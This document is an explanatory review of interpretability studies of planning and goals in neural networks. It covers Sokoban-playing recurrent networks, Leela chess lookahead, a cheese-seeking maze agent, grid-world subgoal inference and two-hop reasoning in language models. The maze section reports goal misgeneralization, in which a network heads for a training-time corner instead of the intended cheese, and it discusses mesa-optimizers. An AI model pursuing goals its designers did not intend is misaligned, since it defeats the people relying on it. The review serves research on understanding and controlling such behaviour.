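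When the researchers drew the probes' predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They could see these routes develop over the first few steps of a level. Some grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and several grew at once. In one example, the network started with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it switched a box to a different target. Bush and colleagues compare this process to bidirectional search, a standard method that works from both the start and the goal until the two searches meet.

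The researchers' main evidence that the network evaluates its plans is that it changes route, and this is the weakest part of their case. The examples are individual levels that they selected. A route can also change because a later computation overwrites an earlier one, without any comparison of the two.

The evidence that the network acts on its plans is stronger. Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route, and they tried to make it take the long one by changing its memory at a few squares:

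new activations at a square = old activations + the probe's direction for the desired answer

They added the direction for "never" along the short route and, where the two routes separate, the direction for the first step of the long route. The table shows the percentage of 200 levels that the network then solved by the long route.

| What the researchers changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
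| The player's route | 95 | 90 | 99 |
| The player's route, using random directions | 34 | 30 | 28 |
| A box's route | 56 | 73 | 81 |
| A box's route, using random directions | 32 | 31 | 4 |

The probes' directions did much better than random ones in every layer, though random directions worked surprisingly often and their success varied widely between sets. The researchers specified only the start of the long route, and the network had to find the rest. But they also marked the short route as unused at every step, so a network that chose one move at a time might have taken the long route because the short one appeared unavailable. As evidence against this explanation, the probes showed in some examples that the whole planned route had changed after four steps.

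Bush and colleagues also found that when the network stood still for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour steadily improved. Among versions of the network saved during the first part of training, those with more readable plans also gained more from extra thinking time. We would expect this if the network uses the time to plan, but the plans' readability and the benefit from extra time could also have increased simply because the network was getting better at the game.

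### A probe that predicts and a probe that controls

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a similar study on difficult levels from the standard collection. They trained probes to predict the two directions, as well as the next box the player would move and the next target it would fill. They then changed the activations to alter each probe's prediction and counted how often the network's actions changed to match.

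| What the probe predicts | Accuracy of prediction (F1, %) | Actions changed as intended (%) | Changed with the best of the alternatives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 86 | 49 | 83 |
| Direction of the player | 72 | 7 | 21 |
| Next box | 74 | 6 | 15 |
| Next target | 54 | 5 | 13 |

The last column counts a trial as a success if the researchers could make the network take any of the alternatives. They added this column because the network often would not push a box to a place where the box would obviously get stuck, so some of the requested changes were unreasonable.

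Three of the four probes predicted well, but only the one for box directions had a strong effect. The probe for the next box was slightly more accurate than the one for the player's direction, yet neither gave the researchers much control.

The result for the player's direction seems to conflict with that of Bush and colleagues, who could redirect the player in at least 90% of levels. The two groups changed the activations in different ways and on different levels. Taufeeque and his co-authors later explained that the player's planned direction affects the next move only when the player is not pushing a box. In the levels that Bush and colleagues built for this test, the player had to walk to the part of the board with the boxes, so the plan for the player would have mattered most there.

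Taufeeque and colleagues also found that making the network stand still for six steps raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%. In the levels that the network could solve only with this extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early without it. The extra time therefore seems to prevent hasty pushes that can make a level unsolvable.

The network sometimes gives itself extra time by walking in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, though every step lowers its score. During these circles, the plan decoded by the probe improves about 60% faster than at comparable moments in other levels. When the researchers made the network stand still for six steps first, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. They also trained versions with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, and these replaced many of the circles with waiting.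 These results are hard to explain if the circles are just mistakes.

None of this shows that the network compares several plans. Taufeeque and colleagues found strong evidence that the network has a plan, meaning a sequence of future actions, but little evidence that it searches, meaning that it generates several possible plans, evaluates their outcomes and selects the best. They could not find a value that the network assigns to each plan, and the levels that took the network longer were not the ones where a standard search program had to examine more positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search.

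### How the network builds a route

A year later, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, gave a more detailed account. They no longer needed probes, because they found that individual parts of the network's memory hold the plan directly. The memory has 96 channels, each with one number for every square. In a channel for "right", a high number on a square means that a box there will later go right. The researchers identified 59 of these *path channels*, which cover the routes of boxes and the player.

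The network builds a route in four steps:

1. It marks short pieces of route next to boxes and targets.
2. Small sets of weights, which the network applies in the same way at every square, extend each piece to the next square. Some extend it forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, much as the tree network climbs from the goal to the root.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same weights carry these back along the route, erasing a path that leads nowhere.
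4. If two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one wins.

When the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 58%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 11%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the weights through which "down" and "right" suppress each other left both routes active. The researchers also used their account to make the network solve a larger level. It had trained only on 10 by 10 grids, but it solved a 40 by 40 level when they strengthened the extending weights by a factor of 1.4.

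The network's method is closer to search than the earlier results suggested. It builds competing pieces of route, discards those that fail and selects among the rest. However, the numbers in the path channels do not measure how good a route is. A shorter route is better because every step loses points, but its numbers are no higher. The network usually takes the shorter route because the pieces built from its two ends meet sooner. When the researchers interfered with this timing, they could make the network take the longer route.

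Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as the first clear example of a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. Whether it qualifies depends on how much evaluation the definition requires. Their account is incomplete, since they could not interpret 21 of the channels. But they found the main parts of the mechanism in four more networks that they trained separately, so it is probably not peculiar to one training run.

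### Choosing chess positions that call for lookahead

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a strong chess program that combines a neural network with a search program. The network suggests promising moves, and the search program explores where they lead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program. On its own, the network chooses a move in a single forward pass and still plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. It was trained to predict the moves that the full program ranked highly after searching, so learning some form of search could improve its predictions.

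The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine its activations square by square, as they did in Sokoban.

A player can choose many chess moves by general principles, so the researchers looked for positions where this would fail. They began with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning move and a known best continuation. They discarded every puzzle that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve. From the rest, they kept the 22,500 that Leela itself solved.

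In one chess position, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn has to take it, and then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The knight move looks like a blunder unless you notice the rook move. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third.

The researchers used the weaker network again to choose altered boards for activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as adding or removing a piece, that greatly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. Then they copied Leela's activations for one square from its run on the changed board into its run on the original.

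In the middle layers, the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice. Replacing its activations in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The same replacement on the most influential of the 61 squares with no special role in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average. In the example, Leela's choice of the knight move therefore depends on information stored at h4, a square that neither the knight nor the pawn touches.

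One attention head in layer 12 often carries this information from the third move's square to the first move's. Removing that connection reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a far larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves, such as a rook along its row and column. The researchers took the heads for the piece that would make the third move and blocked them from reading that piece's future square. The log odds then fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles. Leela seems to use these heads to work out what the piece could do from that square.

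A simple probe could also predict the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same probe on an untrained network. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a related result for a network that draws its chosen move on a picture of the board. Probes on this network could predict the opponent's reply and the move after it more accurately than probes given the board and the correct first move directly.

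### Longer lines, and more than one

Jenner and colleagues studied only the best line of play and did not test whether Leela compares it with others. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended their tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Information about the fifth move often mattered, while the seventh was only faintly readable and seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

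Cruz also selected 609 puzzles in which Leela was divided between two good first moves. Disturbing the square where one line's later move would land often made Leela more likely to start the other line, as you would expect from a player who weighs both lines.

The head in layer 12 was important in puzzles where the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, as in the knight example, and especially when checkmate followed. In other puzzles, different heads mattered or no head stood out. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Leela trained on a huge number of games and may have learned that a certain arrangement of knight, pawn and rook is good for White, and the square h4 would matter to that pattern too. The heads that trace the rook's moves from h4 are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, but a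 pattern could also involve the squares the rook moves to.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined a newer Leela network by breaking its activations into features. They again found lookahead in one of their examples. The 100 features that most affected each of the network's two top-ranked moves overlapped by only 7%, which they take as a sign that Leela evaluates the moves in parallel. However, part of this separation comes from the network's design, because it scores each move using only the squares where the move starts and ends.

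The network can be unreliable. In their main example, White could checkmate at once by taking a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 29% and slightly preferred another capture. When the researchers removed a feature that detects White's pawn on g2, the probability of the checkmate rose to 91%. The network had most of what it needed to find the move, but apparently gave too much weight to defence.

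### When the network finds the move and does not play it

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that an earlier layer of Jenner's network often produces the right move but the final output is a different one. They passed each layer's activations straight to the output stage to see which move the network would have output if it had stopped there. They found 8,648 such puzzles that met nearly the same conditions as Jenner's.

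Lookahead also seemed to work in the puzzles that Leela failed to solve. The third move's square mattered in the same layers, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the puzzles that Leela solved. Sandmann and colleagues argue that the last layers override the result because they are biased towards safe play, which is usually sensible. Most of the winning moves were sacrifices, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead.

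To test this, they changed the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 72% of the 8,648 puzzles. That supports a bias towards safety, but it is weaker evidence that the network had found the answers by lookahead. Since 87% of the overruled puzzles involve a sacrifice, a network that only favoured riskier moves would get many of them right. In a broader set of puzzles, the network with the same change also solved a third of those that no layer had solved before.

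A wrong move is therefore poor evidence that a network did not look ahead. Jenner and colleagues reasonably kept only puzzles that Leela solved, because they needed to know which line of moves to look for. This selection excluded positions where Leela may have looked ahead correctly but the result did not decide its move.

### What hard positions can establish

A weaker network's rules of thumb fail on the puzzles it can't solve. Choosing those puzzles makes a shortcut less likely, but a network with more layers and weights may have better rules of thumb as well as better lookahead. Solving the puzzles therefore doesn't show that Leela looks ahead, and the evidence for that comes from the patching and the attention heads. The harder Sokoban levels have the same limitation, since Guez and colleagues also defined difficulty by what a weaker network failed to solve.

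Selecting puzzles can also change what researchers find. In 83% of Jenner's final puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% in the original collection. The effects were stronger in puzzles with same-square replies than in the others, so the averages describe sacrifices better than chess tactics in general.

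The results also do not show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that it always does. The selected puzzles make up 2.5% of the original collection, but this is not an estimate of how common lookahead is, because Leela may also look ahead in puzzles that the weaker network can solve, and the weaker network may do so too. Puzzles are also unusual positions, chosen because one move is much better than the rest. Random positions from real games would be more representative, but many have several good moves and no single best continuation, so researchers would not know in advance which future squares to examine.

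## Mazes and grid worlds: representing a goal

The goal of a game like Sokoban or chess never changes. A network that plays the game doesn't need to represent the goal, because training can build the preference for winning into all its weights. To study how networks represent goals, researchers need tasks in which the goal varies. Here, a goal representation means information inside the network about what it is heading for, where changing that information changes where the network goes.

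Suppose a network searching a maze for a piece of cheese comes to a fork. If the cheese is equally likely to be down either branch, a network that ignores the cheese will choose correctly half the time, and one that does reliably better must be using the cheese's position. But if the cheese is down the right-hand branch in 95% of the training mazes, a network that always turns right does almost as well as one that uses the cheese's position. The cheese's position therefore has to vary independently of everything else the network could use, such as the starting point, the walls and the edges of the maze.

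If a network always has to find cheese, the task does not force it to represent the cheese as its goal. The network only needs to represent where the cheese is, because its weights can encode the fixed rule of moving toward it. A stricter task would also vary which object the network has to reach and include other objects it has to ignore.

### A network with two possible goals

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network trained to reach cheese in a maze. The network sees a picture of the maze and moves one square at a time. Other researchers had trained it on 100,000 mazes in which the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner. The moves that led to the cheese were often the same as those that led to the corner, so training did little to favor one goal over the other. Researchers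 call it *goal misgeneralization* when a network in a new situation competently pursues a goal that its designers did not intend.

Mini and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere. They studied about 5,200 mazes in which the cheese lay outside its usual block and the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner split at some square. The network reached the cheese in 71% of them. In others it headed for the corner instead, and in some it reached neither.

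Three distances predicted with 82% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese. It was less likely to do so when the cheese was far from the corner, many steps from the fork, or far from the fork in a straight line. The effect of straight-line distance is surprising, because only the number of steps should affect a network that simply plans a route. Mini and colleagues take it as a sign that seeing cheese nearby draws the network towards it. However, leaving this distance out lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, so the evidence is weak.

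"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" concludes that the network has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues. The network could also have a single goal, such as reaching cheese near the top right, that influences its behaviour less when the cheese is farther from that corner.

The network was one of 15, each trained with the cheese in a corner block of a different size, from one square to 15 by 15. The two networks trained with the smallest blocks did not pursue cheese outside the top right area. The other 13 sometimes did, but all were less likely to pursue cheese further from the corner, even after allowing for its distance from the fork. A larger block makes the cheese a better guide than the corner, but the corner remains a useful clue as long as the block stays there.

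### Moving the target inside the network

About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds to the picture of the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels in which high values marked the position of the cheese. This shows only that the network represents where the cheese is, which a network that had learned to avoid cheese would also need to do.

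To find out how the network uses these channels, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the move largely by carrying the cheese's position, but they must also carry some other information about the maze.

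The researchers also removed the cheese and raised a single activation, out of 32,768, at a location of their choice. The network often went there. They measured their success by the typical probability of each step on the direct route to the target:

path probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

Here p₁ to pₜ are the probabilities that the network gives to the correct move at each of the t steps. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the path probability averaged 0.647 when the researchers changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. The difference compounds over a route. If every step had these probabilities, the network would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move 1.3% of the time with one channel changed and 2.6% with all 11 changed. Targets far from the route to the top right corner were harder to reach.

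Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits that they did not find. That seems likely, but the edits may also have worked less well because they only roughly imitate the activations that real cheese produces.

In another experiment, they compared the network's activations on the same maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference while the network ran. In many mazes, the network then behaved as if the cheese were not there. Adding the difference did not make it pursue cheese more strongly. The difference from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same place. The difference therefore seems to determine whether the network detects cheese at a particular location, rather than how strongly it pursues cheese in general.

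The pull towards the corner is less well understood. The researchers could strengthen it by adding the difference in activations between a maze with a path to the extreme top right and one without, but subtracting this difference did not weaken it. The network may not represent the corner as a target, since a general tendency to move up and to the right would produce much the same behaviour.

### What an agent must know to reach many goals

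Richens and colleagues proved that an agent competent at enough multi-step goals must also know what its actions will do. Their simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine these in a fixed sequence, and a goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its sequence. A goal can also allow several sequences, and the agent then succeeds by completing any one of them. An agent with a failure rate δ of 0.5 succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent on every goal up to depth n.

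The either-or goals in the proof amount to bets. Suppose that pushing a certain door opens it 30% of the time, and that the door closes again afterwards. The agent can succeed in either of two ways:

- press the left button, then push the door 20 times and have it open at most k times
- press the right button, then push the door 20 times and have it open more than k times

The agent cannot influence how often the door opens, so the outcome depends only on which button it presses first. The researcher asks for this first move with different values of k. The table shows what the agent can do.

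| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Best possible agent presses | Agent with δ = 0.5 presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24% | 76% | Right | Right |
| 5 | 42% | 58% | Right | Either |
| 6 | 61% | 39% | Left | Either |
| 7 | 77% | 23% | Left | Left |

The best possible agent switches to the left button at k = 6, which matches the door's probability of opening, 6/20 or 0.30. The weaker agent can sometimes choose the worse button, but not at k = 4, where the left button would give it less than half the best possible chance of success. It has to switch at 5, 6 or 7, so its switch point gives an estimate between 0.25 and 0.35. A researcher can repeat this for every action in every state to reconstruct how the whole environment responds.

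The theorem's general error bound is looser. The goals in the example have a depth of 41, one for the button and two for each push, so with δ = 0.5 the bound for the door is 0.14. For a rare event, the bound can be larger than the event's probability. If n is 50 and δ is 0.04, the bound for a transition with a probability of 0.01 is 0.02, so the agent could treat the transition as impossible and still be as competent as the theorem requires.

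An agent whose goals must come true immediately after its first action needs no such model, because it only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely. To prove this, Richens and colleagues considered an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then equally good whatever the probabilities of those effects, so the probabilities can't be inferred from even a perfect agent's choices.

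The original theorem assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation, which leaves open whether an agent could avoid learning its environment by choosing at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* shows that it cannot if its failure rate is below one half. The newer proof also requires the agent to master fewer goals. With 20 pushes, the two options in the example cover more than a million different orders of openings and failures, whereas the newer proof needs only goals that offer two strings of sub-goals.

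### What it means to contain a model

Richens and colleagues describe such an agent as containing a world model because anyone who can give it enough goals can calculate the model from its responses. This does not imply that any part of the network stores the transition probabilities. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and situation would contain a world model in the same sense, without making any predictions.

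The paper's experiment tested the extraction method on agents that learned an explicit model and planned with it, so it does not settle whether an agent without a built-in model would develop one. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Using questions about goals of depth 50, the method recovered the transition probabilities with an average error of 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which shows that the method can work under weaker conditions than the theorem requires.

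The theorem's agents receive their goals as an input, so it also assumes what the maze study was trying to find. Richens and colleagues compare it with two more familiar problems. Planning derives actions from a goal and a world model, and goal inference derives a goal from actions and a world model. The theorem shows how to recover the world model from the actions and the goal. Each problem requires knowing two of the three, so an observer who knows neither an agent's goal nor its world model may be unable to determine either from its behaviour.

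### Subgoals that nobody labelled

A network may also need to represent another agent's goal to predict what that agent will do. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers to predict the moves of agents in a small grid. Each agent had to visit coloured squares in a certain order, and the attempt ended if it stepped on a wrong colour. Every training task combined three of four possible subgoals, each a sequence of two particular colours. The network saw the grid and the agent's moves but was not told the agent's goal.

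This design avoids the main weakness of the cheese mazes. The colours, walls and agent's starting point were placed at random in every episode, so no subgoal had a usual location. The grid also contained colours that the agent had to avoid. A network that worked out the current subgoal could predict the next move better than one that did not.

The researchers trained linear probes to read the current subgoal from the network's activations. The probes' accuracy rose from 30% in the early layers to about 50% around the middle, compared with 25% for guessing among the four subgoals. But in the training tasks, each subgoal was followed by one of only two others, so a probe using only the previous subgoal could be right half the time after the first stage. With guessing in the first stage, its accuracy over three equally long stages would be about 42%. The 50% accuracy is therefore only modest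 evidence that the network inferred subgoals from the agent's movements. The probes' confidence in the correct subgoal also rose as the agent moved towards it, which is stronger evidence.

The stronger evidence comes from steering. Kobayashi and colleagues froze the network and trained a small matrix U for each subgoal, which changes the activations in one layer:

new activations = old activations + U × old activations

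When the researchers switched on the matrix for a subgoal, the network produced moves that led to that subgoal instead of predicting what some agent might do. When they switched on the matrices in the right order, the network completed a task with six subgoals at a high success rate. None of the task's transitions between subgoals had occurred in training, so the network could not have been repeating a familiar sequence. Steering worked best near the middle of the network, which suggests that the later layers turn a subgoal into individual moves.

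The matrices were trained on labelled examples, so some of the knowledge might have come from them rather than from the network. But they generally worked better in networks that had trained for longer on predicting moves, as we would expect if they relied on something those networks had already learned. The researchers also trained a second network, without any labels, to steer the first. It learned to change its steering almost exactly when the agent moved on to a new subgoal. This pattern did not appear when they trained both networks together from scratch.

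The individual signals that the second network learned were less reliable. In a version of the task with a simulated four-legged robot, inserting the signal for a colour partway through an episode raised the share of attempts that reached that colour from 23% to 36%. For a pair of colours that never followed each other in training, the share rose from 10% to 24%.

### A language model in a grid world

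These networks learned only from data about mazes and grids. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for similar representations in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. They showed the model a grid in text, with letters marking its position and the goal, and asked for the shortest route. The model reasoned in writing before each move.

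The researchers reflected and rotated the grids, and swapped the starting point with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance. A model with a fixed preference for one corner, like the maze network, would probably have done worse on some of them. The model did get worse as the grids became harder, from always making an optimal move on open grids to doing so 67% of the time in the most maze-like ones. It may have been unable to find the route, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that it was pursuing the goal less.

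To see what the model represents, Arghal and colleagues trained probes on its activations at the end of the prompt and again at the end of its reasoning. The table shows the results before and after reasoning.

| What the probe had to predict | Before reasoning (%) | After reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The contents of each square | 75 | 60 |
| The model's next move | 41.5 | 66.5 |

The map was imprecise, and the probe often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal. Even on 15 by 15 grids, though, it placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average. A linear probe got only 39% of squares right on 11 by 11 grids, compared with 76% for a larger probe. Longer plans were hard to decode at either stage. Before reasoning, the probe got the first five moves all correct 7.3% of the time. Random moves would be expected to do so 0.1% of the time, but they are a poor comparison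 because real routes often continue in the same direction.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations from the layout of the grid towards the next action. This may be because the model has usually chosen a move by the end of its reasoning, so the move is easy to decode and the last few tokens no longer need to encode the layout.

The prompt marks the goal with a letter, and the probes would give the same result if the model merely remembered where that letter was, so they do not show that the model represents the goal as a goal. The researchers therefore checked whether the model's moves fitted the decoded map. Of the moves that were not the best on the real grid, 58% would have been the best on the decoded one, which they take as a sign that many mistakes come from an inaccurate map. But some of these matches would occur by chance, because there are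 only four possible moves and often more than one is good. Overall, the moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded map.

Activation patching was inconclusive. Activations were copied between pairs of grids that differed in the position of the goal or of the model. Copying a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, even at the tokens where the probes could read the map. Copying all the layers at the grid tokens did change it, but that is almost the same as giving the model a different grid, so it reveals little. In the maze network, by contrast, changing one activation was often enough to move the target.

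### The pull of a useless key

Arghal and colleagues also added a key to some of the grids. In one version, a locked door blocks the way and the model has to fetch the key first. In another, there is no door, so the key is useless. A third version has two equally short paths to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. They compared this version with the same grid without the key.

| Version | Reached the goal (%) | Best possible moves (%) | Picked up the key (%) |
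|---|---|---|---|
| Key needed for a door | 100 | 98.7 | 100 |
| Useless key, no door | 98.9 | 97.2 | 17 |
| Two paths, useless key on one | 71.4 | 76.0 | 67.3 |
| Two paths, no key | 75.5 | 74.3 | – |

The behavior in the first version is consistent with a model that pursues a goal and fetches the key only as a means to it, but also with a model that collects keys for their own sake. As with the cheese and the corner, the two models would behave differently only when fetching the key is no longer a step toward the goal.

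Without the door, the model picked up the key in only 17% of runs, so it does not reliably pursue collecting keys as a goal. But 75% of its mistakes were moves towards the key. On the two-path grid, it took the key about two thirds of the time. This suggests that it prefers the path with the key, although the study does not report how often it chose the same path when the key was absent. Its success rate was four percentage points lower with the key, which could easily be chance in about 100 pairs of runs.

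Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress, perhaps from text about games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. The prompt may also contribute, because it explains how keys and doors work and stresses that the model must pick up the key before it can open a door. A model that applied this instruction too readily would fetch the key even when there was no door. It would do this without valuing keys, because it would have the intended goal but mistakenly believe that it needed the key to reach it.

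These explanations predict different behaviour in new situations. If the model fetches the key because it wrongly represents the key as necessary, a prompt stating that the key is useless should stop it. If it fetches the key because of an association learned in training, it might continue despite that prompt but stop if the researchers replaced the key with an unfamiliar symbol that had the same function.

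## Invented facts: two-step reasoning and the effect of artificial training

Associations from ordinary text may have drawn GPT-OSS-20B towards a key it did not need. They can also let a language model answer a question correctly without the reasoning that the question seems to require. For example, a model can answer the two-step question "Who is the spouse of the singer of 'Imagine'?" by recalling that John Lennon sang the song and then that his wife was Yoko Ono. Researchers call Lennon the *bridge entity*, because he connects the two facts but does not appear in the question. But many documents mention both "Imagine" and Ono, so a model could also have learned to associate the two directly.

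Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "United States" because her name appeared near it in training, or because it is a common answer. They therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. It is hard to be sure that none remain, because a large model's training text is enormous and often secret.

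In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided the problem by inventing the facts. Suppose Russ is married to Hay, Hay was born in a city called Showing, and no document mentions both Russ and Showing. A model can then do better than chance at naming the birthplace of Russ's spouse only by combining the two facts.

### Experiments with invented facts

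Balesni and his co-authors generated 693 such trios of person, spouse and city, and wrote each question in 30 ways. To teach the models to combine facts, they trained them on the separate facts and the two-step question for 450 trios, with the question answered both with and without written reasoning. For the other 243, they trained the models only on the separate facts and kept the two-step question for the test.

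All four models tested recalled the individual facts. They did well on new two-step questions when they could write out the bridge, but were at chance when they could not. For the two open models, the researchers also compared the loss on the right city with the loss on cities shuffled between questions. The two losses were nearly identical throughout training, so these models did not favour the right answer even slightly.

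The model may have failed because it stored the facts in the wrong layers. A forward pass cannot go back to an earlier layer, so the model has to find the spouse before it reaches the layers that store the birthplace. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to store the first facts in its lower layers and the second facts in higher ones, but it still failed. They had already doubted this explanation, because about half the pairs would be in the right order if facts were stored at random depths.

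They also added a loss that rewarded an intermediate layer for representing the bridge. The model learned to do this for its training questions but not for new ones.

The table shows how the results depended on where the model got the facts.

| Source of the two facts | Models | Score without written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o | Chance |
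| Both invented, in the same training document | Llama 3 8B | Above chance |
| Both invented, in the prompt | Llama 3 8B | Above chance |
| First invented, second learned in pretraining | Llama 3 8B | About 20% |

The second row is weak evidence of two-step reasoning. Balesni and colleagues point out that a document that mentions both Russ and Showing lets the model learn to predict one directly from the other. The invented facts were supposed to remove this shortcut. In the third row, the model has to combine the facts but not recall them.

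The last row is the most informative. The researchers taught the model invented facts linking fictional people to real things, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language was Scala. They then asked it who created that language. Across 17 sets of about 20 facts each, the model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. A two-step score of 20% therefore means that it combined the two facts in roughly three in ten of the cases where it knew both, if we ignore lucky guesses. Shortcuts are unlikely to explain the overall result, because although a Finnish surname like Virtanen might hint at a country of birth, nothing in the name hints at Scala.

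### How the precaution may have caused the failure

The last experiment by Balesni and his co-authors shows that language models can combine separately learned facts without writing out the intermediate step. They might have concluded the opposite from the first experiment alone. Preliminary tests suggested that differences in learning rate, length of training or the number of paraphrases did not explain why the results differed.

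Balesni and his co-authors suspect that training on separate facts teaches the model to represent Hay as a word to output, whereas the second step requires Hay as something to look up. But the model learned Nadia's favourite language in the same way, so this alone does not explain why it could combine that fact with a real one. They leave explaining the difference between the two experiments to future research.

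Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a likely reason in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on invented facts and used only some of those facts in two-step training questions. The networks learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact had already been the second step in another question. If the networks had seen the second fact only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance however long training lasted.

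The lower layers found the bridge in both cases, but the upper layers caused the trouble. For a single fact, the lower layers find the answer, so the upper layers learn only to output it, not to look anything up. Accuracy improved substantially when Zhang and his co-authors trained the upper layers to look up the unpractised facts. It also improved when they made the network run the same four layers twice, so that the layers that had learned to look up the first fact could look up the second.

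Balesni's first experiment has the same gap. Each invented spouse appeared in two single facts and one two-step question. To rule out memorisation, the researchers had to withhold that question for the test trios, which removed the model's only practice at using the second fact as a second step. The model has probably had such practice with facts about Scala from ordinary text. If this is right, a model should fail when the first fact is real and the second invented. Balesni and his co-authors conclude that one natural fact is enough, but they tested only an invented first fact with a real second one.

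A fairer test could give each bridge several spouses or friends, train the model on two-step questions about some of these people, and test it on the others. The test questions would still require both facts, but the model would have practiced using the second fact in two-step questions during training.

Repeating layers does not always solve the problem. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) found that both a standard and a looped transformer failed on almost all questions whose bridge had not appeared in any two-step training example. Networks that passed the bridge to the second loop as an input token answered nearly all of these questions, but only when they were trained to predict just the answers. When they were trained to predict every token, as language models are, their accuracy rose and then fell.

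### A repair that leaves the reasoning alone

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) provides more direct evidence that the way a model learns a fact can prevent it from using that fact. Shi trained models on changed facts about real entities, such as a person's new citizenship, and asked them questions such as who the head of state of that person's country is. The models could repeat at least 97% of the new facts. The table shows the percentage of two-step questions they answered correctly without writing out their reasoning.

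| Model | Original facts | New fact, ordinary training | New fact, Shi's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54 | 30 | 71 |
| Llama-3-8B | 51 | 30 | 62 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52 | 30 | 63 |

If a person's new country of citizenship is Japan, the phrase "the country of citizenship of" followed by the person's name should produce activations like those for Japan, but after ordinary training it did not. Shi replaced the activations at the end of this phrase with those the original model produces when it reads "This is about Japan". In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions to about 55%, from 21% to 28% depending on the training method. Inserting activations for an unrelated entity did not help. The model could evidently still perform the second step once it had the right input.

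Shi's method trains the phrase to produce those activations, by adding a term to the loss:

extra loss = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

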